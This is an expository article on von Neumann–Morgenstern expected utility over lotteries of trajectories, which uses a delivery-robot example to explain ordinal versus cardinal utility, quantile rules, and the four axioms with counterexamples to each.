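# Von Neumann–Morgenstern expected utility over lotteries of trajectories: from ordinal preference to cardinal utility

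## What are trajectories, lotteries over them, and preferences between lotteries?

Von Neumann–Morgenstern expected utility theory is about choice under risk, where options have uncertain results with known probabilities. Its central theorem concerns an agent that can rank all such options. If the ranking obeys four axioms, we can assign each possible result a number, called its utility, so that the agent prefers one option to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility. An option's expected utility is the average utility of its results, weighted by their probabilities. A result can be a sum of money, a state of health, or a trajectory, which is a whole course of events in which an agent passes through one situation after another and acts in each. With trajectories as results, the theory covers agents that act over many steps, such as a card player or a robot on its rounds.

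### Origins

Expected utility is about two centuries older than the theorem. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, trace it to Daniel Bernoulli, who proposed it in 1738 to solve the St. Petersburg paradox. A casino tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and pays one ducat if heads comes on the first toss, two if on the second, four if on the third, and so on. Each possible length of the game adds half a ducat to the expected payment (1/2 × 1, 1/4 × 2, 1/8 × 4), so the expected payment is infinite. Yet hardly anyone would pay more than a few ducats to play. Bernoulli argued that an extra ducat matters less to a person who already has many, and he took utility to be the logarithm of wealth. For a gambler who owns nothing else, the expected logarithm of the prize is log 2, so the game is worth two ducats to her.

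Bernoulli assumed that utility is logarithmic and that averaging utilities is correct. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern instead started from preferences between risky options. They argued that if those preferences meet certain conditions, there is a utility for which averaging is correct. They conceded that this practically defines utility as the thing one may average. The first edition stated the axioms without the proof, which the second edition (1947) added in an appendix.

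### A delivery robot

Suppose a robot has to carry a parcel from a depot to an office at the top of a flight of stairs. There is also a ramp, which is safe but slow. Four trajectories are possible, from best to worst:

- **a**: the robot takes the stairs and arrives on time;
- **b**: it takes the ramp and arrives late;
- **c**: it stays at the depot;
- **d**: it falls on the stairs and destroys the parcel.

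The stairs are dry with probability 0.7 and wet with probability 0.3. The robot never falls on dry stairs but falls with probability 2/3 on wet ones.

"The robot's preferences" can mean the preferences of whoever sets its task. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) distinguish an agent's own goals from a designer's goals for it, and they extend their treatment from the first case to the second. The definitions below apply to both.

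### Trajectories and policies

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh build trajectories out of transitions. A transition is a triple (s, x, s′) in which the agent is in state s, takes action x and ends up in state s′. A trajectory is a finite sequence of transitions, each of which begins in the state where the previous one ended. Bowling and colleagues use the word "history" and record what the agent observes instead of the state of the world. In both cases, the full record of a run counts as one outcome.

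A trajectory records the actions and the states in between, so two runs that end in the same place can be different outcomes. For example, the robot reaches the office in both a and b. An agent may care about the route, the delay or a rule broken on the way. The theorem does not require the value of a trajectory to be the sum of rewards for its steps.

Whoever sets up the problem decides how much detail to include in the record. A robot that climbs wet stairs safely passes through different states from one that climbs dry stairs, but the example counts both runs as a. That is harmless only if the weather does not matter in itself. A designer who cared whether the stairs were wet during a safe climb would need five trajectories instead of four.

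A policy is a rule that gives, for each possible past, the action to take or a probability for each action. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had the same notion under the name of strategy, a set of rules that tells a player how to behave in every possible situation of the game. The robot has three policies under consideration:

- "Stairs": take the stairs whatever the weather.
- "Ramp": take the ramp whatever the weather.
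- "Stairs only if dry": look at the stairs, take them if they are dry, and otherwise stay at the depot.

A robot that cannot tell wet stairs from dry ones could not follow the third policy. Game theorists represent this limitation by grouping the histories that a player cannot tell apart when choosing.

Whole trajectories are a natural kind of outcome for this theory because it developed alongside the study of games, where players care about how the whole play turns out. Schulte and Delgrande (2004), in *Representing von Neumann–Morgenstern games in the situation calculus*, give a standard definition, which they credit to von Neumann, Morgenstern and the mathematician Harold Kuhn. A game is a tree of histories. At some points a player moves, at others chance moves with given probabilities, and each player's payoff attaches only to complete histories. In one of their examples, an internet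 server spends 4 cents to pass on a news item and later receives 6 cents from the reader. Its payoff of 2 cents attaches to the complete sequence of moves. Schulte and Delgrande also treat planning by a single agent as a game against an environment that is indifferent to the result.

Treating the whole course of events as the outcome also deals with a difficulty about time. Von Neumann and Morgenstern wanted to avoid preferences between events at different dates, so they placed all the events at one standard moment, preferably in the near future. A trajectory extends over time, but its description includes when things happen, such as the lateness in b. One can therefore compare a with b once, before the robot sets out, without a separate theory of how to weigh earlier events against later ones.

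### From a policy to a lottery

When the environment involves chance, a policy determines only the probability of each trajectory. Economists call a probability distribution over outcomes a lottery. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Preferences under uncertainty*, use the word for any alternative whose consequence is random.

Bowling and colleagues give the formula that leads from policy to lottery. Write a trajectory as s₁, x₁, s₂, x₂, …, sₙ, xₙ, with states s and actions x. Let e(sᵢ | past) be the probability that the environment produces state sᵢ after everything that has happened so far, and let π(xᵢ | past) be the probability that the policy then selects action xᵢ. The probability of the trajectory is the product of all these factors:

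P(s₁, x₁, …, sₙ, xₙ) = e(s₁) · π(x₁ | s₁) · e(s₂ | s₁, x₁) · π(x₂ | s₁, x₁, s₂) · … · e(sₙ | past) · π(xₙ | past)

A trajectory's probability is a product of factors that come alternately from the environment and the policy. The probabilities of all trajectories of length n add up to 1 because summing over the last action gives 1 whatever came before, summing next over the last state gives 1 again, and the same holds at each step back to the start. The product formula also holds in Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's setting, where the environment's factors are simpler because the chance of the next state depends only on the present state and action.

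For the robot the first state is the weather, the first action is the choice of route, and the second state is the result, after which the robot stops. Under "stairs" the sequence "wet, stairs, fall" has probability 0.3 × 1 × 2/3 = 0.2. The other sequences follow in the same way:

| Sequence | Trajectory | "Stairs" | "Ramp" | "Stairs only if dry" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dry, stairs, on time | a | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
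| wet, stairs, on time | a | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| dry or wet, ramp, late | b | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| wet, stays at depot | c | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| wet, stairs, fall | d | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The first two rows both count as a. So "stairs" gives the lottery 0.8a + 0.2d, "ramp" gives b with certainty, and "stairs only if dry" gives 0.7a + 0.3c.

From here on, we compare policies only by their lotteries, so two policies with the same lottery are equally good. Bowling and colleagues explicitly assume that preferences between policies agree with preferences between the distributions over histories that the policies induce. Someone who objects that how a choice is made also matters can often include that in the trajectories, which already contain the actions.

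For tasks with no last step, Bowling and colleagues compare policies by their distributions over the first n steps. They count one policy as at least as good as another if its distribution is at least as good for every n from some point on. The robot's errand ends, and finite trajectories are enough to state and prove the theorem. Lotteries that give positive probability to only finitely many trajectories are also enough, and they keep every expected value a finite sum.

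The probabilities must be defined before the preferences. Von Neumann and Morgenstern therefore took probability to be frequency in long runs rather than a personal estimate, which they thought too weak a basis for a numerical utility. On their reading, two falls in three is the frequency of falls over many climbs of wet stairs. They added in a footnote that one could also axiomatize probability and preference together, but left this for another occasion.

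### Mixtures, and lotteries of lotteries

From two lotteries L and M and a number p between 0 and 1 one can form the mixture pL + (1−p)M, which yields L with probability p and M otherwise. It gives each trajectory τ the probability p·L(τ) + (1−p)·M(τ). If the robot tosses a fair coin at the depot and follows "stairs" on heads and "ramp" on tails, the result is

½(0.8a + 0.2d) + ½b = 0.4a + 0.5b + 0.1d.

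The plus signs in a lottery list the trajectories that may happen, each with its probability. They don't stand for ordinary addition because, as Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out, outcomes can't be multiplied or added. The robot gets one of the trajectories, not a bit of each. Von Neumann and Morgenstern stress that the alternatives in a combination are mutually exclusive, so they can't improve or spoil each other as two goods in the same basket can.

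The equals sign in that line needs more care. On the left is a gamble in two stages, a coin toss and then whatever happens on the stairs. On the right is a gamble in one stage. To treat them as the same lottery is to assume that only the final probabilities matter. This is the reduction of compound lotteries, and in the 1944 book it is an axiom:

α(βu + (1−β)v) + (1−α)v = γu + (1−γ)v, where γ = αβ.

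Suppose the coin decides between "stairs" and a certain fall. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.8, the two-stage gamble 0.5(0.8a + 0.2d) + 0.5d reduces to 0.4a + 0.6d. Most later authors do not state this reduction as an axiom. They define lotteries as probability distributions, and Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh remark that a compound lottery can always be simplified into a single one. This is true by definition, but it is still an assumption about preferences, made by choosing distributions as the objects the agent ranks. Such an agent cannot rank the two-stage gamble above or below its one-stage equivalent, because both are the same distribution.

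People might prefer two draws to one because they enjoy suspense, or one draw to two because they dread it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern asked whether taking a chance might have its own utility, which using expectations would wipe out. They thought the reduction axiom came closest to excluding this. They kept the axiom because it seemed plausible unless one used a more refined psychology than economics then had. They added that one cannot formulate a "specific utility of gambling" within their system without contradiction.

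The assumption that a two-stage gamble can be reduced to a one-stage gamble is less restrictive than it looks when outcomes are trajectories. If the second draw means an anxious hour of waiting, that hour is part of the trajectory, so the two gambles lead to different trajectories and the agent may prefer either. The agent only has to ignore staging that makes no difference to the trajectories. The robot's 0.8 chance of arriving on time already combines two stages, the weather and then the robot's footing, into one probability.

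### Preference, indifference and representation

A preference relation ≿ ranks pairs of lotteries, where L ≿ M means that L is at least as good as M to the agent. If L ≿ M holds and M ≿ L does not, the agent strictly prefers L, written L ≻ M. If both hold, the agent is indifferent, written L ∼ M. A trajectory is the same thing as a lottery that yields it with probability 1, so preferences between trajectories are a special case of preferences between lotteries. The robot's order is a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d.

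Indifference is a judgment that two options are equally good, which differs from having no view about how they compare. Bowling and colleagues describe one person who would be equally satisfied with an apple or a banana, and another who finds it impossible to compare two virtues, such as justice and mercy.

The relation covers far more lotteries than the robot will ever face. None of its three policies, nor any mixture of them, yields 0.5a + 0.5d, but the relation still ranks that lottery. Bowling and colleagues treat the goal as a ranking of all distributions over histories, with no reference to the environment. The environment only limits which distributions an agent can bring about. So if the caretaker puts grit on the wet stairs, this changes the lottery for "stairs" but not the preferences.

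A utility function U on lotteries represents the preference relation if, for all lotteries L and M,

L ≿ M exactly when U(L) ≥ U(M).

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh describe such a function as an encoding of the preferences. It need not correspond to anything that the agent feels or computes. The definition also does not mention expectations. A von Neumann–Morgenstern utility does more: it is a function u on trajectories alone, and the expected value

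U(L) = Σ L(τ) · u(τ), summed over the trajectories τ,

represents the preferences between lotteries. One number for each trajectory then fixes the ranking of infinitely many lotteries. For the robot, four numbers would do. "Stairs" would have the value 0.8u(a) + 0.2u(d), "ramp" the value u(b), and "stairs only if dry" the value 0.7u(a) + 0.3u(c).

Whether such a u exists depends on the four axioms, and we don't yet have its values. We know only that a is better than b, b than c, and c than d. To rank the robot's three policies, we need to know more about its preferences, because "stairs" offers the best chance of an on-time delivery but is the only policy that can destroy the parcel, while "ramp" is sure to be late.

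## What can an ordinal utility over trajectories tell us, and what can it not?

The robot's order a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d ranks trajectories and involves no lotteries. We can represent it by assigning higher numbers to better trajectories. Only the order of these numbers is meaningful, so economists call them an ordinal utility.

### From a ranking to numbers

The ranking must be complete, meaning that of any two trajectories, at least one is at least as good as the other. It must also be transitive, meaning that if x ≿ y and y ≿ z, then x ≿ z. No utility function can represent a ranking that breaks either condition, because the ordering of real numbers is complete and transitive. An agent that preferred a to b, b to c and c to a would need u(a) > u(b) > u(c) > u(a), which is impossible.

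If there are finitely many trajectories, these conditions are also sufficient. In *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, Osborne and Rubinstein (2023) construct the utility by assigning 1 to the worst trajectory and any that tie with it, and removing them. They then assign 2 to the worst of the rest, and so on until none remain. For the robot, d gets 1, c gets 2, b gets 3 and a gets 4.

There is always a worst trajectory to remove. We can find one by going through the set and keeping the worse of the two trajectories at each comparison. Completeness guarantees that any two trajectories can be compared, and transitivity guarantees that the last one kept is no better than any other. A trajectory removed later is strictly better than one removed earlier, because equally bad trajectories are removed together.

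A robot with finitely many states and actions, but no limit on the length of its runs, has infinitely many trajectories. If the parcel can arrive after any number of minutes, and later is always worse, there is no worst trajectory and the elimination cannot start. But we can still list the trajectories, because only finitely many have any given length, and assign them numbers one at a time. The first gets 0. Each later one gets the same number as an earlier trajectory if the two tie. Otherwise it gets a number strictly between those of the already numbered trajectories ranked just below and just above it, with −1 or 1 as the limit if there is no such trajectory. This is always possible because there is another number between any two different numbers. For example, arrival after one, two and three minutes might get 0, −1/2 and −3/4.

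These constructions involve arbitrary choices, and different choices give different utilities. How different can they be? Suppose u represents the ranking and f is strictly increasing, so that larger inputs always give larger outputs. Then f(u) represents the ranking too:

x ≿ y exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y), which holds exactly when f(u(x)) ≥ f(u(y)).

Conversely, suppose u and v both represent the ranking. Define f by f(u(x)) = v(x) for every trajectory x. Each input to f has only one output, because if u(x) = u(y), the agent is indifferent between x and y, so v(x) = v(y). f is also strictly increasing, because if u(x) > u(y), then x ≻ y, so v(x) > v(y). So the utilities that represent a ranking are exactly the strictly increasing transformations of any one of them.

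### A ranking that no utility represents

With a continuum of trajectories, completeness and transitivity are no longer enough to guarantee a utility function. Suppose each run has a safety score x and a speed score y, which can be any real numbers from 0 to 1. The designer always prefers the safer run, and considers speed only if two runs are exactly equally safe. This is called a lexicographic order because dictionaries order words the same way, by the first letter and then by the second.

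Suppose a utility u represented this preference, which ranks runs by safety first and speed second. For each safety score x, the run (x, 1) is better than (x, 0), so u(x, 1) is greater than u(x, 0) and some rational number lies between them. The intervals for different safety scores do not overlap, because the slowest run at a higher score is better than the fastest run at a lower one. Each safety score would therefore have its own rational number. But there are uncountably many scores and only countably many rational numbers, so u cannot exist.

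A preference with the same kind of priority has a utility function if the set is finite. In an example from Osborne and Rubinstein, a cinema-goer wants to sit as far back as possible and, within a row, as far to the left as possible. The cinema has 40 rows of 50 seats, and the elimination method assigns the seats utilities from 1 to 2,000. A utility also exists if the designer rounds both scores to three decimals.

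Gérard Debreu proved in 1954 that a ranking of, for example, the points of a square has a continuous utility if the ranking is complete, transitive and continuous. A ranking is continuous in his sense if, whenever x ≻ y, every alternative close enough to x is better than every alternative close enough to y. The designer's ranking fails this condition because (1, 1) is better than (1, 0), but (0.999, 1) is worse than (1, 0). Von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom concerns mixtures rather than nearby alternatives, and lexicographic preferences over lotteries can violate it.

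### Why order satisfied the economists

Alfred Marshall, Léon Walras and most other economists of the late nineteenth century thought utility was a quantity that could be measured given enough facts. *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value* (Hicks and Allen, 1934) credits Vilfredo Pareto with showing that this was a mistake. Choices reveal a scale of preferences, but they do not determine a particular utility function. We can number successive positions on the scale 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, and both series fit the same choices equally well.

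Hicks and Allen argued that the theory of prices needs only the order of preferences. Economists used to explain a consumer's purchases by marginal utility, the extra utility from a little more of a good. Hicks and Allen instead used the marginal rate of substitution, which is how much of one good would just make up for losing a little of another, per unit lost. This rate is the ratio of the two marginal utilities, and it is the same for every utility that represents the preferences. Take U = xy for quantities x and y of two goods. The marginal utilities are y and x, with ratio y/x. For U² they are 2xy² and 2x²y, and the ratio is still y/x. A consumer who faces market prices buys until this ratio equals the ratio of the prices, whichever utility we use.

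Pareto himself and Francis Edgeworth had called two goods complementary if more of one raises the marginal utility of the other. This definition does not survive in ordinal theory, because goods can be complementary under U = xy but not under log U = log x + log y, which represents the same preferences. Edgeworth had also defended measurable utility, arguing that theories of public finance depended on it. Hicks and Allen replied that economists could build more general theories and recover the old ones as special cases by adding an ethical postulate.

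They also hoped that the same logic would apply to the theory of risk. In one sense it does, since an agent can rank lotteries as well as certain outcomes. But their argument that a preference ordering is enough is about a consumer who knows what each purchase will bring.

An ordinal utility is enough to choose a policy when each policy leads to one known trajectory, because choosing a policy then amounts to choosing a trajectory. If the robot knows that the stairs are dry, "stairs" and "stairs only if dry" both lead to a, and "ramp" leads to b, so the robot only needs to know which of a and b it prefers. Similarly, a program that looks for the shortest route on a fixed map finds the same route whether it minimises the route's length or its square.

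### Where order is not enough

Now let chance in. Give a, b, c and d the utilities 3, 2, 1 and 0. Squares and square roots of these numbers keep their order, so all three sets of numbers are the same ordinal utility. Compare b for certain with an even chance of a or c:

| Utility | a | b | c | d | b for certain | ½a + ½c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| u² | 9 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
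| √u | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.37 |

By expected value, the lottery and b tie under u, the lottery is better under the square of u, and b is better under the square root. The robot's order of trajectories gives us no basis for choosing among these results. The same problem arises for any lottery in which both a and c have a positive chance, because an increasing transformation can move b's number close enough to a's to make b better than the lottery, or close enough to c's to make it worse.

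The robot's real choice is just as open. Its three policies have these expected values, with one more set of numbers in the same order:

| Numbers for a, b, c, d | "Stairs" | "Ramp" | "Stairs only if dry" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 2.4 | 2 | 2.4 |
| 9, 4, 1, 0 | 7.2 | 4 | 6.6 |
| 1.73, 1.41, 1, 0 | 1.39 | 1.41 | 1.51 |
| 10, 9, 1, 0 | 8 | 9 | 7.3 |

"Stairs" ranks first with the squares and last with the square roots, and "ramp" ranks first in the bottom row. Asking the designer to compare more pairs of trajectories would not help, because error-free answers would only repeat the same order.

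*Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory* (Rostek, 2010) describes the same difficulty for careers, school grades and online ratings, where we may know only how the outcomes rank. To compute expected utilities, we first have to assign numbers to the outcomes, and the choice then depends on those numbers rather than on the ranking.

### What order does settle

Some pairs of lotteries have the same ranking under every increasing transformation of the utility. For example, 0.8a + 0.2d always ranks above 0.7a + 0.3d, because it gives a higher chance of the best trajectory, a, and a lower chance of the worst, d. This is called first-order stochastic dominance. A lottery L dominates a lottery M if, for every trajectory τ, the probability of getting τ or something better is at least as high under L as under M, and for some τ it is strictly higher. This definition uses only the order of the trajectories.

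To see why dominance is exactly what the transformations agree on, let v be any utility with the robot's order, and let G(τ) be the probability that a lottery yields τ or something better. Then the lottery's expected utility is

v(d) + G(c)·[v(c) − v(d)] + G(b)·[v(b) − v(c)] + G(a)·[v(a) − v(b)].

Every run has utility at least v(d). With probability G(c) its utility also includes the step from d up to c, with probability G(b) the step from c up to b as well, and so on. The steps are all positive, so if L dominates M, L has the higher expected utility whatever the sizes of the steps. If M has the higher G at some trajectory, we can make the step up to that trajectory large enough relative to the others that M has the higher expected utility. The same argument works for any finite number of trajectories, with one step between each level and the next.

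Here are the values of G for the robot's policies and for 0.7a + 0.3d:

| Lottery | a | b or better | c or better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8a + 0.2d ("stairs") | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.7a + 0.3d | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| b ("ramp") | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7a + 0.3c ("stairs only if dry") | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 |

The first row beats the second in every column. Among the three policies, though, each has a higher number than each of the others in some column, so none dominates another. From the formula, "stairs" beats "ramp" exactly when

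0.8·[v(a) − v(b)] > 0.2·[v(b) − v(d)],

that is, when the step from b up to a is more than a quarter of the distance from d up to b. An ordinal utility leaves the ratio of these differences completely open.

If a task can only succeed or fail, the lottery with the higher chance of success dominates, however large the utility difference between success and failure. The order of the outcomes is therefore enough to decide every choice between lotteries, but this is no longer true when there are three or more levels of outcome.

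A ranking of trajectories doesn't imply that the agent prefers a dominating lottery. That takes a further, mild assumption about its preferences between lotteries. Manski (1986), in *Ordinal Utility Models of Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, remarks that everyone seems to accept this assumption as part of rational behaviour under uncertainty. Any agent that maximises expected utility satisfies it.

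### Rules that use only order

One could also replace expected value with a rule that needs only the order. Manski studied agents that maximise a quantile, such as the median. If we line up many runs of a policy from worst to best, the α-quantile is the trajectory a fraction α of the way along the line. The agent chooses the policy whose α-quantile is best. A strictly increasing transformation of the utilities preserves the order of the trajectories, so it can't change the choice.

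The robot's choice depends on α. At α = 0.1, "stairs" yields d, "ramp" yields b and "stairs only if dry" yields c, so the robot chooses "ramp". At α = 0.25, "stairs" yields a and the other two are unchanged, so it chooses "stairs". At the median, "stairs" and "stairs only if dry" both yield a, so the rule ranks them equally. Manski shows that a higher α means more willingness to take risks. Rostek adds that the lowest α selects the policy with the best worst case, and the highest α selects the one with the best best case. A quantile rule therefore ranks the robot's policies, but somebody has to choose α, because the order of the trajectories doesn't determine it.

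A quantile rule also ignores how good or bad the outcomes are on either side of the quantile. A robot that maximises the median is indifferent between a for certain and 0.51a + 0.49d, although the second policy destroys the parcel in almost half of its runs. Manski considers it a flaw to be indifferent between a lottery and one that it dominates, and proposes breaking ties by comparing further quantiles in turn. Rostek defends quantile rules for outcomes that we can only rank, but advises against them where the spread of outcomes matters.

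Few other rules use only the order of outcomes. Fadina, Liu and Wang (2022), in *One axiom to rule them all*, consider rules that summarise each probability distribution over numbers as a single number. They prove that quantiles are the only such rules for which applying any continuous increasing function to the outcomes changes the summary by the same function. Manski discusses another rule that uses only order, which is to maximise the probability of doing better than some fixed outcome. The theorem doesn't cover this rule because it summarises a lottery by a probability, not by a point on the scale of outcomes. If the robot maximises its chance of doing better than c, it takes the ramp and ignores the difference between a late delivery and one on time.

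Quantile rules can also change their ranking of two lotteries when the same risk is added to both. A median maximiser is indifferent between a for certain and 0.6a + 0.4d, since both have median a. Suppose we add a 0.4 chance of a fall, d, before either lottery begins. The first becomes 0.6a + 0.4d, with median a, and the second becomes 0.36a + 0.64d, with median d, so the agent strictly prefers the first. ENS's lecture notes *Reinforcement Learning* (2025) show that this makes planning difficult. Planning backwards from the last step relies on keeping one value for each situation and combining these values to evaluate earlier choices. Medians do not allow this, because two situations with the same median may need to be valued differently one step earlier.

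## What do the four axioms require?

The four axioms are conditions on how an agent ranks lotteries. Let L, M and N be any lotteries over trajectories. Bowling and colleagues state the axioms in this form:

- Completeness: L ≿ M or M ≿ L, or both.
- Transitivity: if L ≿ M and M ≿ N, then L ≿ N.
- Independence: for every p strictly between 0 and 1, L ≿ M exactly when pL + (1−p)N ≿ pM + (1−p)N.
- Continuity: if L ≿ M and M ≿ N, there is a p from 0 to 1 such that pL + (1−p)N ∼ M.

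The first two axioms extend the conditions needed for an ordinal utility from trajectories to lotteries. The other two are about mixtures of lotteries, so they have no counterpart in a ranking of trajectories alone.

### The axioms applied to the robot

Completeness requires the designer to compare "stairs" (0.8a + 0.2d) with "ramp" (b for certain). The designer may find them equally good but may not decline to judge. By transitivity, a designer who prefers "stairs" to "ramp" and "ramp" to "stairs only if dry" must also prefer "stairs" to "stairs only if dry".

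Independence simplifies the comparison between "stairs" and "stairs only if dry". With probability 0.7 the stairs are dry and both policies lead to a. The policies differ only on wet stairs, where the first gives a one-in-three chance of a and otherwise d, and the second gives c:

"stairs" = 0.7a + 0.3(⅓a + ⅔d)

"stairs only if dry" = 0.7a + 0.3c

Under the axiom, the designer prefers "stairs" exactly when they prefer ⅓a + ⅔d to c. The probability of dry weather doesn't affect this preference, as long as wet weather is possible. What happens in dry weather doesn't affect it either, as long as it is the same under both policies.

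Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, gives the usual argument for this with a coin that lands heads with probability p:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | L | N |
| Option B | M | N |

If the coin lands tails, the agent gets N under either option, so its choice matters only if the coin lands heads. In that case A gives L and B gives M, so the agent should prefer A to B exactly when it prefers L to M. The median maximiser from the last section breaks this rule. Independence is the axiom that opponents of expected utility most often attack, as Fishburn and Wakker note in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences* (1995).

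Suppose the robot can take stairs on which it arrives on time with probability p and falls otherwise. At p = 1 the stairs give a, which is better than the ramp, and at p = 0 they give d, which is worse. Continuity requires that the stairs and the ramp be equally good at some p strictly between 0 and 1. It does not fix this break-even point, so one designer may put it at 0.6 and another, with a more valuable parcel, at 0.999.

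### Four rankings that break one axiom each

None of the axioms follows from the other three. To show this, we need for each axiom a ranking that breaks it and obeys the rest. Three of the four examples below combine several expected utilities, and they all obey independence for the same reason. If U is an expected utility, then

U(pL + (1−p)N) = p·U(L) + (1−p)·U(N).

When we compare pL + (1−p)N with pM + (1−p)N, the term (1−p)·U(N) is on both sides and cancels, so the comparison depends only on U(L) and U(M).

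For transitivity, let three managers vote. Each ranks lotteries by expected utility, and L ≿ M means that at least two managers find L at least as good as M. All three put the trajectories in the order a, b, c, d, but their utilities differ:

| Manager | Utilities of a, b, c, d | Policies from best to worst, with expected utilities |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10, 9, 1, 0 | "ramp" (9), "stairs" (8), "stairs only if dry" (7.3) |
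| Second | √3, √2, 1, 0 | "stairs only if dry" (1.51), "ramp" (1.41), "stairs" (1.39) |
| Third | 9, 4, 1, 0 | "stairs" (7.2), "stairs only if dry" (6.6), "ramp" (4) |

The first and second managers prefer "ramp" to "stairs", the first and third prefer "stairs" to "stairs only if dry", and the second and third prefer "stairs only if dry" to "ramp". The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, although the majority ranks the trajectories themselves consistently.

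The other axioms hold. With three managers, at least two must agree that L is at least as good as M or that M is at least as good as L, so the ranking is complete. Mixing in a third lottery changes no manager's vote, which gives independence. Continuity follows from the differences between each manager's expected utility for pL + (1−p)N and their expected utility for M. The majority finds the mixture at least as good as M exactly when the median of these three differences is zero or more, and finds M at least as good as the mixture exactly when the median is zero or less. If L ≿ M ≿ N, the median is at most zero at p = 0 and at least zero at p = 1. Because the median is continuous in p, it equals zero for some p, where the majority is indifferent between the mixture and M.

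For independence, let the designer dislike variance. Score the trajectories 3, 2, 1 and 0, and value a lottery at its expected score minus a quarter of the variance of the score. "Stairs" has an expected score of 2.4 and a variance of 1.44, so its value is 2.04, slightly more than the 2 of "ramp". Now let a fair coin decide between the chosen policy and a certain fall:

| Lottery | Expected score | Variance | Value |
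|---|---|---|---|
| "Stairs": 0.8a + 0.2d | 2.4 | 1.44 | 2.04 |
| "Ramp": b | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| ½ "stairs" + ½d | 1.2 | 2.16 | 0.66 |
| ½ "ramp" + ½d | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |

The coin reverses the ranking because variance measures how far results lie from the average of the whole lottery. The added chance of a fall lowers that average, so an on-time delivery is further from it and adds more to the variance than before. Completeness and transitivity hold because each lottery gets a single number. Continuity holds because the value of pL + (1−p)N is a quadratic function of p, which has no jumps and so takes every value between those of N and L.

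A designer who puts safety first satisfies every axiom except continuity. Of two lotteries, this designer prefers the one with the lower chance of d, or, if the chances are equal, the one with the higher expected score. This is a lexicographic ranking with two expected utilities, the first of which is 1 for a, b and c and 0 for d. The ranking is complete and transitive, and it obeys independence because mixing preserves both the comparison of safety and the comparison of scores. It violates continuity because no p makes the mixture pa + (1−p)d exactly as good as b. If p is below 1, the mixture carries some risk of a fall and is worse than b. If p is 1, the mixture is a, which is better than b.

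Completeness can fail when two managers must agree. Suppose L ≿ M means that both managers find L at least as good as M. One manager has utilities 3, 2, 1, 0 and prefers "stairs" to "ramp", with expected utilities of 2.4 and 2. The other has utilities 10, 9, 1, 0 and prefers "ramp" to "stairs", with expected utilities of 9 and 8. Neither policy is then at least as good as the other under ≿, so completeness fails. Transitivity and independence still hold, because they hold for each manager separately.

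Unanimity breaks continuity as stated above. The managers agree that a ≻ b ≻ d, but the first is indifferent between b and pa + (1−p)d only at p = 2/3 and the second only at p = 0.9, so no p makes both indifferent. Unanimity does satisfy a different version of continuity, which requires two sets to be closed (to contain their own limits) for all L, M and N: the set of p for which pL + (1−p)N ≿ M, and the set of p for which M ≿ pL + (1−p)N. In the example, the first set is [0.9, 1] and the second is [0, 2/3]. Both sets are closed in general because the values of p that satisfy one manager form a closed interval (possibly empty), and the overlap of two closed intervals is closed.

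There is also a trivial ranking that breaks only completeness under either version. An agent that finds each lottery exactly as good as itself, and can't compare any two different lotteries, obeys the other three axioms.

### Versions of continuity

Fishburn uses a third version, called the Archimedean axiom. If L ≻ M ≻ N, there must be p and q strictly between 0 and 1 with

pL + (1−p)N ≻ M ≻ qL + (1−q)N.

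For the robot, this means that stairs with some risk of a fall can still be better than the ramp, and stairs with some chance of success can still be worse. The axiom doesn't require a risk level at which the stairs and the ramp are exactly tied.

The three versions are equivalent if the other axioms hold. HET Website's *The von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theory* derives the exact tie from the Archimedean version. By independence, more reliable stairs are always better, so there is a boundary reliability below which the ramp is better and above which the stairs are better. If the stairs were strictly better at the boundary itself, the Archimedean axiom would imply that they were still better at some lower reliability, which contradicts the definition of the boundary. The same argument in the other direction shows that the ramp can't be strictly better there either, so the two are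 equally good.

The argument is shorter with closed sets. If L ≿ M ≿ N, the two sets of p are both non-empty, and by completeness they cover the interval from 0 to 1. Two non-empty closed sets that cover an interval must share a point, and at that value of p the agent is indifferent between M and the mixture of L and N.

Both arguments rely on completeness. Without it, the versions of continuity are no longer equivalent, and unanimity also violates the Archimedean version. The two managers agree that 0.9a + 0.1d is at least as good as b, because its expected utility is 2.7 against 2 for the first manager and 9 against 9 for the second. But adding any further chance of d, however small, makes the second manager prefer b. Anyone studying incomplete preferences therefore has to choose a version of continuity carefully.

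### Versions of independence

Fishburn and Wakker list three forms of independence, each of which describes what happens when we mix L and M with the same N in the same proportion:

- Indifference form: if L ∼ M, the mixtures are equally good.
- Weak form: if L ≿ M, the mixture with L is at least as good as the mixture with M.
- Strict form: if L ≻ M, the mixture with L is strictly better.

The axiom as stated at the start of this section implies all three forms, because it holds in both directions, from the ranking of L and M to the ranking of the mixtures and back. Fishburn and Wakker call the three forms equivalent given suitable ordering and continuity conditions.

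A weaker form of independence is enough only with a stronger form of continuity. Suppose a designer finds every lottery with any chance of d as bad as d itself, and all other lotteries equally good. This ranking is complete and transitive and obeys both the weak and the indifference form of independence. It also passes the exact-tie version of continuity, since with only two levels of goodness the middle lottery always ties with one of the other two, and the Archimedean version, since no three lotteries are strictly ranked. Yet no vNM utility fits it, because the designer is indifferent between ½a + ½d and d, which would require u(a) = u(d), although a ≻ d. The strict form of independence excludes this designer. So does continuity with closed sets, because d is at least as good as pa + (1−p)d for every p below 1 but not at p = 1.

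### How independence joined the list

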